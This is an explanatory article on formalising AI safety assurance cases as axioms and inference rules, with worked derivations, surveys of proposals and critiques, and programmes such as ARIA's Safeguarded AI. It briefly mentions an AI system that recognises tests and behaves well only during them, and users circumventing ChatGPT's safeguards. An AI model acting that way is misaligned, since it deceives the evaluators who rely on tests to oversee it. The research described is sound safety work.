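# Can assurance cases for AI safety be fully formalised as axioms and inference rules?

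## What is an assurance case, and what would it mean to formalise all of one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The method comes from industries where a failure can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and list car making, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that now use it. AI developers came to it recently. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

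Most assurance cases consist of ordinary sentences, set out as prose, tables or diagrams, and people judge them by reading them. Some researchers want authors to write every assumption as an axiom or an inference rule, so that a computer can check the reasoning. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on what counts as formalising and what counts as the whole case.

### The parts of a case

An assurance case has four parts: claims, evidence, argument and context. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the firm Adelard, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is what people have measured, tested or analysed. The argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to claims, and from smaller claims to larger ones. Context specifies what the words refer to, including the version of the system, its job and its surroundings.

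John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wrote out a small example of an assurance case in words in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). The top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Two sets of documents supply the context, one defining the system and the other describing its operating role. Three claims about hazards support the top claim: engineers have eliminated hazard H1, the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. A fourth claim, which is easy to overlook, is that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards.

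Each of these lower claims has its own evidence. The evidence for H1 is a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about the design. The evidence for H2 and H3 is a fault-tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The evidence that the list is complete is a record of how the engineers searched for hazards. Rushby calls a step from claims to a higher claim a reasoning step, and a step from evidence to a claim an evidential step. A reviewer can test a reasoning step by thinking and discussing, but someone has to examine the evidence to test an evidential step.

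Context is the least settled part of an assurance case. Rushby reports an analysis by Patrick Graydon, a researcher on safety arguments, of the context note "control system definition" in this same example. The note might be a claim that the system in service matches its definition on paper, extra information, or, as Graydon prefers, only an explanation of what "control system" means. Someone skimming the case will hardly notice the difference, but anyone who translates the case into logic has to choose. A claim that the system matches its definition can be false, so it needs its own axiom, whereas a definition only fixes how people use a word.

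Two diagram notations are in common use. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published its third reference version, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. In GSN, a rectangle is a goal, which is GSN's term for a claim; a parallelogram is a strategy, which describes how lower goals support a higher one; and a circle is a solution, which points to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is Adelard's notation, and its nodes are claims, arguments and evidence. Rushby finds the two notations similar in content. They differ in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, and CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification of each step, while GSN puts more on the overall structure. Both permit some links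 with no stated reasoning. In the original GSN version of the control-system example, the top goal connects directly to two lower goals, and readers have to work out for themselves why the lower goals suffice. Rushby worries that different readers will supply different reasons.

### What "formal" can mean

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* critically surveys twenty papers that propose formalising such arguments. It distinguishes three issues that people conflate by using the same word for all of them.

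The mildest kind of formalisation is fixed syntax, meaning rules about which elements of a case may connect to which. GSN's rules are written in English and allow, for example, one goal to directly support another. A tool can enforce such rules without interpreting the text inside each box, so a diagram with perfect syntax can contain nonsense. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) offers a stricter version, a formal grammar that generates every permitted case. It also goes well beyond syntax by modelling each goal as a predicate applied to a subject, such as "is free of deadlock" applied to a model of the system, and by defining when a set of lower goals establishes the higher one.

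The statements themselves can also be written either in symbols or in natural language. Graydon's example is the sentence "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground", which in symbols becomes ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Before anyone can use the formula, somebody has to explain in English what on_grnd and threv_en stand for. A case written in symbols therefore still needs natural language, in the glossary that defines them.

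In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive step, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence may still overturn it. Graydon observes that most safety arguments contain an inductive step roughly like this: the engineers searched for hazards adequately and have managed every hazard they found, so they have managed every hazard. An accident from a hazard that nobody had thought of would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. An author can make the step deductive by strengthening the premise about the search to "the engineers have identified all hazards", but believing that premise still requires an inductive inference from "we looked hard" to "we found everything".

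An argument can be formal in one of these senses and not in the others. "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" is deductive but written in plain English. A GSN diagram has fixed syntax, but its boxes usually hold ordinary sentences that support each other inductively. An assurance case written as axioms and inference rules must be formal in all three senses, and making it deductive is the hard part. Translating sentences into symbols mostly takes work, but turning a judgement of likelihood into a strict consequence means finding an additional premise that somebody is prepared to defend.

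### Axioms, rules and derivations

An axiom is a statement assumed without proof in a formal system. An inference rule permits a conclusion of one form from premises of given forms. The best-known rule, modus ponens, permits the conclusion "B" from the premises "A" and "if A then B". A derivation is a finite sequence of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules.

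The top of the control-system case can be written in four lines. Let U(x) mean that all hazards of system x are under control, S(x) mean that x is acceptably safe, and c be the control system. The sign ∀x means "for every x", and → means "if ... then".

1. ∀x (U(x) → S(x)). Any system whose hazards are all under control is acceptably safe. Axiom.
2. U(c) → S(c). If the control system's hazards are all under control, it is acceptably safe. From line 1, by the rule that what holds of everything holds of any named thing.
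3. U(c). The control system's hazards are all under control. Axiom.
4. S(c). The control system is acceptably safe. From lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens.

A program can check this without any information about what a hazard is. It compares each line with the list of axioms and the patterns of the rules, so it would accept the same four lines if U meant "is a man" and S meant "is mortal". In Rushby's terms, line 1 serves as a reasoning step, which people have to judge by reflection, while line 3 summarises what the evidence is supposed to have established. Logicians call both lines nonlogical axioms because they concern a particular subject rather than logic itself.

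An author could also have turned line 1 into a rule: from U(x), infer S(x). The derivation would then shrink to two lines, with U(c) as its only axiom. The assumption would be as doubtful as before, but a reviewer who reads only the axioms would miss it, which is why the demand covers rules as well as axioms.

A set of axioms and inference rules is a calculus. Logicians want a calculus to be sound, meaning that it derives only conclusions that follow from the premises, and complete, meaning that it derives every conclusion that follows. A conclusion follows from premises if no way of interpreting the nonlogical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A calculus whose only rule is "from A and B, conclude 'A and B'" is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A calculus that permits any conclusion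 from any premises is complete, but it is useless because it is unsound.

The word "sound" has another meaning when applied to arguments. For Rushby, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a looser standard, on which a safety case is logically sound when its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps pass a preset threshold of probability or credibility. On Rushby's usage, an argument made in a sound calculus can still be unsound if even one of its axioms about the world is false.

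### Three readings of "fully formalised"

Suppose now that somebody asks whether a whole assurance case can be fully formalised. The question has at least three readings.

1. Checkable derivation: the author has stated every premise and every step of this particular argument, so that a machine can check the derivation.
2. Proved premises: every premise of the argument has a proof of its own.
3. One calculus for everything: a single fixed set of axioms and rules captures every valid argument.

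A checkable derivation is the most modest of these, but it still takes work because ordinary arguments leave out premises. Barrett and colleagues give an invented example from a case about AI and cyberattacks, which claims that the developer will take the AI system offline within seven days of somebody detecting a new type of attack. Three lower claims support this, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. However good the evidence for those three, the seven-day limit does not follow from them, since time could pass between the activities. The missing premise is a side-claim that the activities happen in sequence and without delay. With that added, two elementary rules are enough: one joins the three lower claims into a single "and" statement, and the other, modus ponens, derives the seven-day claim.

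The side-claim also gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge, which is a large part of its benefit. An evaluator who suspects a delay between two of the activities now knows which sentence to dispute. The dispute is over whether to believe the premises, so the derivation stays correct either way.

A derivation establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. In the control-system case, Rushby labels the step from the separate hazards to overall safety as deductive, then remarks that the label is wrong as things stand, because the step assumes that the hazards are independent and ignores their combinations. Two hazards might each be rare enough to tolerate but be intolerable together. In the four-line version, this mistake would make line 1 a false generalisation, but a proof checker would still accept all four lines.

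Proving the premises too would not remove the risk, because each proof would need premises of its own. Line 3, for example, follows from the claims that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards and that each is under control, but those claims then need proof. The figure for H2 depends on a fault tree and on failure rates for the system's parts. Eventually the chain of proofs ends in a team's belief that it had thought of everything, or in measurements, which no rule of logic can produce. Rushby leaves the truth of premises to human judgement alone. Barrett and colleagues likewise place evidence outside logic, with reviewers judging whether it seems strong enough to proceed as though the premise were true.

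So if full formalisation requires the premises to be proved, a case about a physical system cannot be fully formalised, and better software will not change that. Some claims can meet this standard, though. "Either H1 has been eliminated or it has not" can be proved in ordinary logic without any nonlogical premises. More usefully, engineers can sometimes prove that a program's source code meets a formal specification. Graydon explains that this is possible because source code is already a formal object, so the proof compares one formal text with another rather than proving a claim about a system in the world.

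Haley and colleagues build the division into their method. Their security argument, which Graydon reprints, has an outer and an inner part. The outer part is a derivation of eleven numbered lines, five of them premises, that a machine could check. The inner part supports the premises in structured English. One premise is that anybody who presents personnel-department credentials belongs to the personnel department. The grounds are that administrators hand the credentials over in person and that the administrators are honest and reliable. The inner part also records a possible rebuttal, that a member of the department may be dishonest. The outer argument is completely formal if formalising requires only a checkable derivation, but most of the work remains if the premises must also be proved.

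The demand for one calculus differs because it concerns logics rather than any particular safety case. It also excludes inductive arguments, because their conclusions do not strictly follow from their premises. Rushby says there is no generally agreed way to assess those arguments. Whether one calculus can capture every valid deductive argument depends on the language. The four-line derivation uses first-order logic, in which "for every" ranges over individual things, such as systems or hazards. First-order logic has calculi that are both sound and complete, so one fixed set of rules captures every valid argument stated in it. Second-order logic, in which "for every" may also range over properties, has no such calculus under its standard interpretation.

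Some second-order safety arguments can be formalised, even though incompleteness means that any sound calculus will miss some valid ones. If the argument under review has a derivation in the chosen calculus, a machine can check that derivation line by line. The argument's premises will still rest on tests and judgement.

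## Who asks for every assumption to be an axiom or an inference rule, and why?

Engineers and computer scientists who study assurance cases have suggested making every assumption an axiom or an inference rule, in stronger and weaker forms, since the early 1990s. More recently, some AI researchers have asked for something similar because they doubt that testing alone can show that an advanced AI system is safe. Both groups want a derivation that a machine can check, but neither expects anyone to prove every premise.

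### From formal statements to a theory and a proof

In 1992 Forder described an early program for editing safety arguments and suggested in passing that the arguments could contain formal statements. A computer could then detect inconsistencies within an argument, or between an argument and a model of the system. Graydon includes the remark in his survey because it shows how early the idea appeared.

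In 1995, Bishop and Bloomfield described a "deterministic" kind of safety argument in which evidence supplies the axioms, predicate logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists") supplies the inference rules, and the argument is a proof. They intended it for only part of a safety case, to show that certain dangerous behaviours cannot credibly occur, given some assumptions and a model of the real world. The supporting evidence could include a separate validation of the model's assumptions and an independent check of the proof.

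In 2006 and 2008, Haley and colleagues developed a security method based on a similar division, between the outer and inner arguments described earlier. They call the premises of the outer argument "trust assumptions".

Haley and colleagues illustrate the outer part with a personnel-department example. It proves D → H, meaning that whenever D holds, the user belongs to the personnel department. The proof first assumes D. The premise D → Y then gives Y, and the premise Y → V & C gives V and C. C means that the user has presented personnel-department credentials, and the premise C → H means that anybody with such credentials belongs to the department, so H follows. Assuming D therefore leads to H, which proves D → H. The example also includes a premise I → V, but no later line uses it. A reviewer could delete it without breaking the proof, but without C → H the proof could not reach H.

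According to Haley and colleagues, building the outer argument first reveals which properties of the system's surroundings are critical for security. Some of their industrial partners saw no use in it and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments. The researchers answered that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner arguments test. Graydon points out that they did not explain why the outer argument has to be formal. A careful list of assumptions in English might have been enough, although it would have been harder to notice from such a list that the conclusion doesn't depend on one of the premises.

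The fullest version of the demand came from Japan, in Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012). *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory* treats an assurance case as a formal theory paired with a proof in that theory. The theory contains the vocabulary and the basic assumptions, and the proof contains only reasoning. In the four-line derivation about the control system, the symbols and the two axioms would belong to the theory, and the two derived lines to the proof.

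Takeyama and Kinoshita object that GSN and CAE do not make such presumptions explicit enough. In a theory, whoever wrote the ambiguous context note "control system definition" would have to place it either in the vocabulary or among the assumptions. Takeyama and Kinoshita also expect rebuttals, because modern systems change and people describe them vaguely. Separating the theory from the proof helps critics, who can reject an assumption in the theory without finding any fault in the proof. Takeyama and Kinoshita wrote their framework in Agda, a language for both programs and proofs. IPA, a Japanese information-technology agency, describes formalised assurance cases as research intended to take consistency checking further.

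Rushby came to assurance cases from formal verification, where, he said, everything looks like a proof. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), he told a workshop he had come to realise that an assurance case is not a proof, because some uncertainties are inherent, such as whether the engineers have identified all the hazards. He still wanted the reasoning to approach the standards of mathematical proof, even where the premises are equivocal (*Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, 2014). In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he proposed accepting evidence as a premise once it passes some threshold of credibility, and reasoning deductively from there.

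### What formalising is supposed to achieve

The main reason, common to all these proposals in some form, is to make assumptions visible. A proof checker cannot fill gaps as readers do, so if an author forgets a premise, like the one about delays in the seven-day example, the derivation fails.

Forder's reason was consistency. Suppose one chapter of a safety case assumes that an operator can stop the system within a minute, and another assumes that the system runs unattended at night. Reviewers could easily miss the conflict in several hundred pages of prose. This matters because in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the system is safe. A program can derive the contradiction from axioms, but only if someone has also written down that an unattended system has no operator to stop it.

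Rushby adds that reviewers could experiment with a formal argument. They could remove or change an assumption and see how the proof fails, as with C → H above, or look at a counterexample, a situation where the premises hold but the conclusion does not. A counterexample is more informative than a failed search for a proof, because the tool may have missed a proof that exists.

He also hopes to save experts time by having a machine check the logic, so that they can concentrate on premises that need judgement. Graydon doubts that the two tasks can be fully separated. In a full-sized argument about software, he expects some premises to look wrong when read alone, such as execution times that engineers measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts a task. Whether such a premise does any harm depends on how the argument uses it, so a reviewer has to read at least some of the formal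 reasoning as well as the premises.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. Of the twenty papers in Graydon's survey, six claim or imply that mechanical checking justifies more confidence in a conclusion, and none backs the claim with substantial evidence. Rushby conceded in 2010 that the value of checking depends on whether faulty logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases. He suspected it might be, because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own verification proofs, but he called for experiments.

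Formalising an argument also means that fewer people can follow it. Brunel and Cazin, who wrote safety claims in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds at different times, remarked that the argument ultimately has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic. A group including Basir, Denney and Fischer scaled back its plans after trying to generate safety arguments automatically from proofs. In 2009 the group expected to produce a comprehensive safety case for a program, but by 2012 it was generating only the fragments about software correctness and joining them to manually written arguments about the wider system.

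### Guaranteed safe AI

In AI, the demand starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Test results also carry over to real use only if the inputs are similar, and an AI system that could recognise a test and behave well only during it would break that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of the most dangerous systems to present a safety case with a quantitative guarantee, which they propose to build from three components.

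- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

In logical terms, the world model supplies the axioms about the world, the specification states the conclusion, and the certificate is the derivation. The certificate may prove that the system always satisfies the specification, or only that the probability of a violation stays below some bound.

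For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification be a rulebook that ranks rules by priority. The world model would cover the car's other components, the behaviour of other road users, the layout of the road, the weather and the time of day. Experts would write some of the model, and the rest would come from data. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings would take over.

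The proposal's world models range in rigour from no model at all, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to models verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Its verifiers have eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three levels as strong, and these require at least a calculation of how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can list a set of things they might do, and the verifier must establish safety for each.

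Dalrymple and colleagues' reason for writing assumptions down is similar to Takeyama and Kinoshita's, but also involves regulators. In other safety-critical industries, they say, a probabilistic assessment requires the developer to specify every premise needed to deduce that the system meets the required level of risk. Regulators or the public can then challenge those premises. They respond similarly to the complaint that the world is too complex to model, arguing that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit".

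They also show how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. Suppose a system provably satisfies its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is 1,000, this bound is about 99.9% when ε is one in a million but about 37% when ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is the same. The proof about the system does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

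A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it was hard. People could therefore use a proof even if they do not trust the AI system that produced it.

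Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. Special hardware would run only code with such a proof. Other secure devices would check for compliance before a physical action. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. People would stay in charge of writing the specifications, with help from AI.

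The two proposals treat neural networks differently. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an AI system however it was made, and a verifier could check the outputs of one that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, so they would use neural networks to discover algorithms and then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case. An automated method extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Unlike addition, however, "do not harm people" has no obvious specification.

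### The dispute over the physical world

Scepticism about provable safety predates both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI is feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, August 2024) contains the most detailed objection. Its central point is that nobody has a formal proof of safety for any engineered system operating in the physical world. Drones, for example, do not come with proofs that they cannot crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without AI, so examples would already exist if they were remotely practical.

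The closest case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to establish that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. They did not prove anything about the landing or the effects of a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of that risk.

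He thinks biology is much harder. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered twenty minutes in a single minimal cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesis machine, buyers would have to know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ordinary safety cases also include the premise that the system in service matches its definition on paper.

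According to a comment published with the essay, it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a machine could meet that specification without anybody simulating a body. The comment is right about that example, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies to this second proposal, although a useful bound may not require a full simulation.

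Proponents also reply that critics have misread their claim. They claim that if a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of it exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. They do not claim that formal methods can secure every property one might want. Tegmark and Omohundro had already expressed the same idea as a warning that where no proof of safety exists, a hostile AGI will very likely find and exploit the weakness.

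Some proponents support this reply with Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which first-order logic can derive every conclusion that follows from given axioms. But somebody must first supply the axioms. A drone might never crash because its parts happen to be free of defects and it never meets a storm. Unless those facts are among the axioms or follow from them, no proof will establish that the drone is safe. The reply gives a good reason to write out whatever supports a guarantee, but it does not answer Dickson's doubt that anyone can write accurate enough axioms about bodies, minds and societies.

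The two sides are closer on software. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile for powerful AI systems, and he expects proofs about cars' approximate models of the road to make cars safer. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety, and thinks anyone who built only such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

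### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contains support for both sides. It lists formal verification, which it says provides a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, among the methods worth pursuing. It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that are open to formal analysis. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned such models with a measurable error, the kind of figure the calculation with ε needs. It presents the complete system as a vision for future research.

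The largest practical test of the idea has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed at first. *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* (t3n, August 2024) described its goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would combine world models with mathematical proofs to check other AI systems in areas such as transport and energy. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that by April 2025 nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One Oxford team was studying AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this technique, partly because it lacked safety guarantees.

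In June 2025 ARIA was still looking for a single team to lead the machine-learning part of the programme, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By late November it had decided against investing in specialised AI systems, and it later marked that part of the programme as cancelled. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that the agency would achieve more by broadening the mathematical tools for such systems to use. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision has not changed.

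In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann recalls that the original 2024 thesis set out to demonstrate economic benefits from frontier AI in business-critical and safety-critical domains. She has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he has become a technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a sharper focus on a toolkit for mathematical assurance and on applying it to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is largely about software, where Dickson too expects formal verification to be useful, though ARIA does not present the new focus as a concession to critics.

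A Google DeepMind project illustrates some of what formal verification can now do. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says researchers spent four weeks using an AI system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved several of its cryptographic guarantees and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. On older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that verification could not succeed while they remained. The proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and people contributed and reviewed work at key stages.

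## How is a safety argument turned into axioms and rules?

Most safety arguments start out as ordinary English, so somebody has to decide what each sentence means in logic before a machine can check the reasoning. This takes less work for an encryption protocol such as Signal's, which is already close to mathematics. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, translates the argument for the control system with hazards H1, H2 and H3, and prints most of the resulting axioms.

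### From prose to four claims

The argument comes from *Safety Case Notations*, in which Michael Holloway of NASA wrote it out in five textual styles for people who prefer words to diagrams. In his prose version, the control system is acceptably safe because the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards and have developed the software to suitable integrity levels, which are grades for the rigour of the development process. Hazard H2 has a stricter limit than hazard H3 because H2 is catastrophic and H3 only "major". The primary protection system reached integrity level 4 and the secondary one level 2.

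Another of Holloway's versions looks like a school geometry proof, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. He wrote "establish" where a textbook would have "prove", because he thinks safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive. Rushby makes the argument deductive by dividing it into four claims:

1. The safety claim is appropriate for this system in its context.
2. A certain set contains all the hazards relevant to that claim.
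3. The system handles every hazard in the set.
4. If all of this holds, the system is safe in its context.

Holloway's premise covers only the hazards that the engineers identified, while Rushby's second claim assumes that the set is complete.

"Handles" covers both elimination and mitigation, and mitigation includes the integrity level of the software. Holloway had put integrity levels in a separate branch of the argument. When Rushby returned to the example in 2013, he remarked that this branch is poorly connected to the rest. It gives levels for two protection systems, but the prose doesn't link either system to a particular hazard. Someone writing axioms has to supply that link, even though a reader of the prose can overlook its absence.

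### The axioms

Rushby's formulas use uninterpreted names, such as `handles` and `safe`, whose only meaning in the logic comes from the axioms. Numbers and the sign ≤ have their usual meaning built in.

The table slightly shortens the printed axioms. It leaves out the context, which never changes. The letters `s` and `h` stand for any system and any hazard, and `system` is the control system.

| Name | Axiom | In words |
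|---|---|---|
| Claim | `good_doc(approp_claim_doc) → appropriate(claim, system)` | If the document defending the safety claim is good, the claim is appropriate. |
| Hazard list | `good_doc(hazard_doc) → allhazards(system) = {H1, H2, H3}` | If the hazard analysis is good, these are all the hazards. |
| Severity | `good_doc(hazard_doc) → severity(H2) = catastrophic` | If the hazard analysis is good, H2 is catastrophic. |
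| Limit | `max_prob(catastrophic) = 1/1,000,000` | A catastrophic hazard may occur at most once in a million years on average. |
| Required level | `sil(catastrophic) = 5` | A catastrophic hazard requires software of integrity level 5. |
| Fault tree | `good_doc(H2_fta_doc) → fta(system, H2) ≤ 1/1,000,000` | If the fault-tree document is good, H2 is within one in a million per year. |
| Achieved level | `good_doc(H2_integrity_doc) → integrity(system, H2) = 5` | If the integrity document is good, the software reached level 5 for H2. |
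| Mitigation | `mitigate(s, h)` holds exactly when `fta(s, h) ≤ max_prob(severity(h))` and `integrity(s, h) ≥ sil(severity(h))` | Mitigation means meeting both the probability limit and the required level. |
| Handling | `mitigate(s, h) → handles(s, h)` | Mitigating a hazard is an acceptable way to handle it. |
| Top level | If `appropriate(claim, system)`, and `handles(system, h)` for every `h` in `allhazards(system)`, then `safe(system)` | A system that handles all its hazards is safe, given an appropriate claim. |

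Level 5 replaces Holloway's level 4. This does not affect the logic as long as the required and achieved levels come from the same scale.

Some of these axioms concern only this control system, while the mitigation and handling axioms apply to any system. The top-level axiom is an instance of a general tactic of listing the hazards and showing that the system handles each one. Rushby hopes the engineering community can review such tactics once and then reuse them.

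The table also makes a weak point easy to find. Statistical testing can measure software failure rates down to roughly one in ten thousand uses. For lower rates, engineers generally rely on integrity levels. But Rushby writes in the same paper that there is no clear justification for matching integrity levels to failure probabilities, because the recommended practices are really about making software correct. A reviewer who shares this doubt should question the required-level axiom, even if the documents about H2 are good.

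The same prose can also yield different sets of axioms. In Rushby's 2013 version, a catastrophic hazard counts as handled if the development process reached level 4, and a major one if it reached level 2. That axiom contains no fault-tree figure. A proof checker would accept a correct derivation from whichever set is used, so someone still has to compare the axioms with what the engineers meant.

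### How a reviewer's judgement enters

The four documents in the table each appear inside the predicate `good_doc`, which is how human judgement enters the proof. If reviewers accept the hazard analysis, they add the axiom `good_doc(hazard_doc)`. The prover can then combine it with the hazard-list axiom to derive that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards.

Rushby acknowledges that the inference is trivial, but he values the record it leaves, which links a document to the claim it supports and to somebody's judgement that the document is adequate. He suggests attaching the documents to their names in the formulas, so that a prover could list those behind a conclusion. Variants of `good_doc` could separate the developers' opinion of a document from an independent evaluator's.

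### The derivation, line by line

With sign-offs for the two documents about H2 and for the hazard analysis, the proof that the system handles H2 takes twelve lines.

1. `good_doc(hazard_doc)`. Sign-off.
2. `severity(H2) = catastrophic`. From line 1 and the severity axiom, by modus ponens.
3. `max_prob(severity(H2)) = 1/1,000,000`. From line 2 and the limit axiom, by substituting equals.
4. `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)`. Sign-off.
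5. `fta(system, H2) ≤ 1/1,000,000`. From line 4 and the fault-tree axiom.
6. `fta(system, H2) ≤ max_prob(severity(H2))`. From lines 3 and 5.
7. `good_doc(H2_integrity_doc)`. Sign-off.
8. `integrity(system, H2) = 5`. From line 7 and the achieved-level axiom.
9. `sil(severity(H2)) = 5`. From line 2 and the required-level axiom.
10. `integrity(system, H2) ≥ sil(severity(H2))`. From lines 8 and 9, by arithmetic.
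11. `mitigate(system, H2)`. From lines 6 and 10 and the mitigation axiom.
12. `handles(system, H2)`. From line 11 and the handling axiom.

Rushby does not print the axioms for H1 and H3, but the proof needs the same result for each. H1 requires a sign-off on the formal verification, and H3 follows the pattern of H2 with a looser limit. Given those results, the proof goes on to derive safety.

13. `handles(system, H1)`. From the axioms and sign-off for H1.
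14. `handles(system, H3)`. From the axioms and sign-offs for H3.
15. `allhazards(system) = {H1, H2, H3}`. From line 1 and the hazard-list axiom.
16. `handles(system, h)` for every `h` in `allhazards(system)`. From lines 12 to 15, since each member of the set is H1, H2 or H3.
17. `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)`. Sign-off.
18. `appropriate(claim, system)`. From line 17 and the claim axiom.
19. `safe(system)`. From lines 16 and 18 and the top-level axiom.

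Rushby reports that PVS, a verification system with a higher-order logic, can check the example in seconds. PVS can also list the axioms used in a proof. For a fuller version of the example, the list contained the top-level axiom, the axioms for eliminating and mitigating hazards, and the axioms that give each severity its probability limit and integrity level. It also contained the `good_doc` sign-offs, which covered the appropriateness of the claim, the identification and severity of the hazards, the formal verification of H1, the fault-tree figures for H2 and H3, and the integrity level of the software. An evaluator could use these sign-offs as a list of documents to read.

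### Removing the hazard sign-off

If the reviewers withdraw their approval of the hazard analysis, line 1 is removed. The proof then fails at line 2, well before the list of hazards is used at line 15, because the severity of H2 also depends on that analysis. The fault-tree figure in line 5 still holds, but without a severity there is no limit to compare it with, so `handles(system, H2)` cannot be derived.

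Now suppose the engineers move the severities into a separate document, and the reviewers approve that document. The proof that the system handles H1, H2 and H3 works again, but line 15 is still missing. The remaining axioms allow a fourth hazard, H4, that the system does not handle. In that situation every remaining axiom is true and `safe(system)` is false, so safety cannot be correctly proved from those axioms.

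The system might still be safe even though the proof failed, because the top-level axiom gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for safety. Its developers no longer have a valid argument that it is safe, but they can repair the hazard analysis or find another argument.

### What Rushby leaves outside the logic

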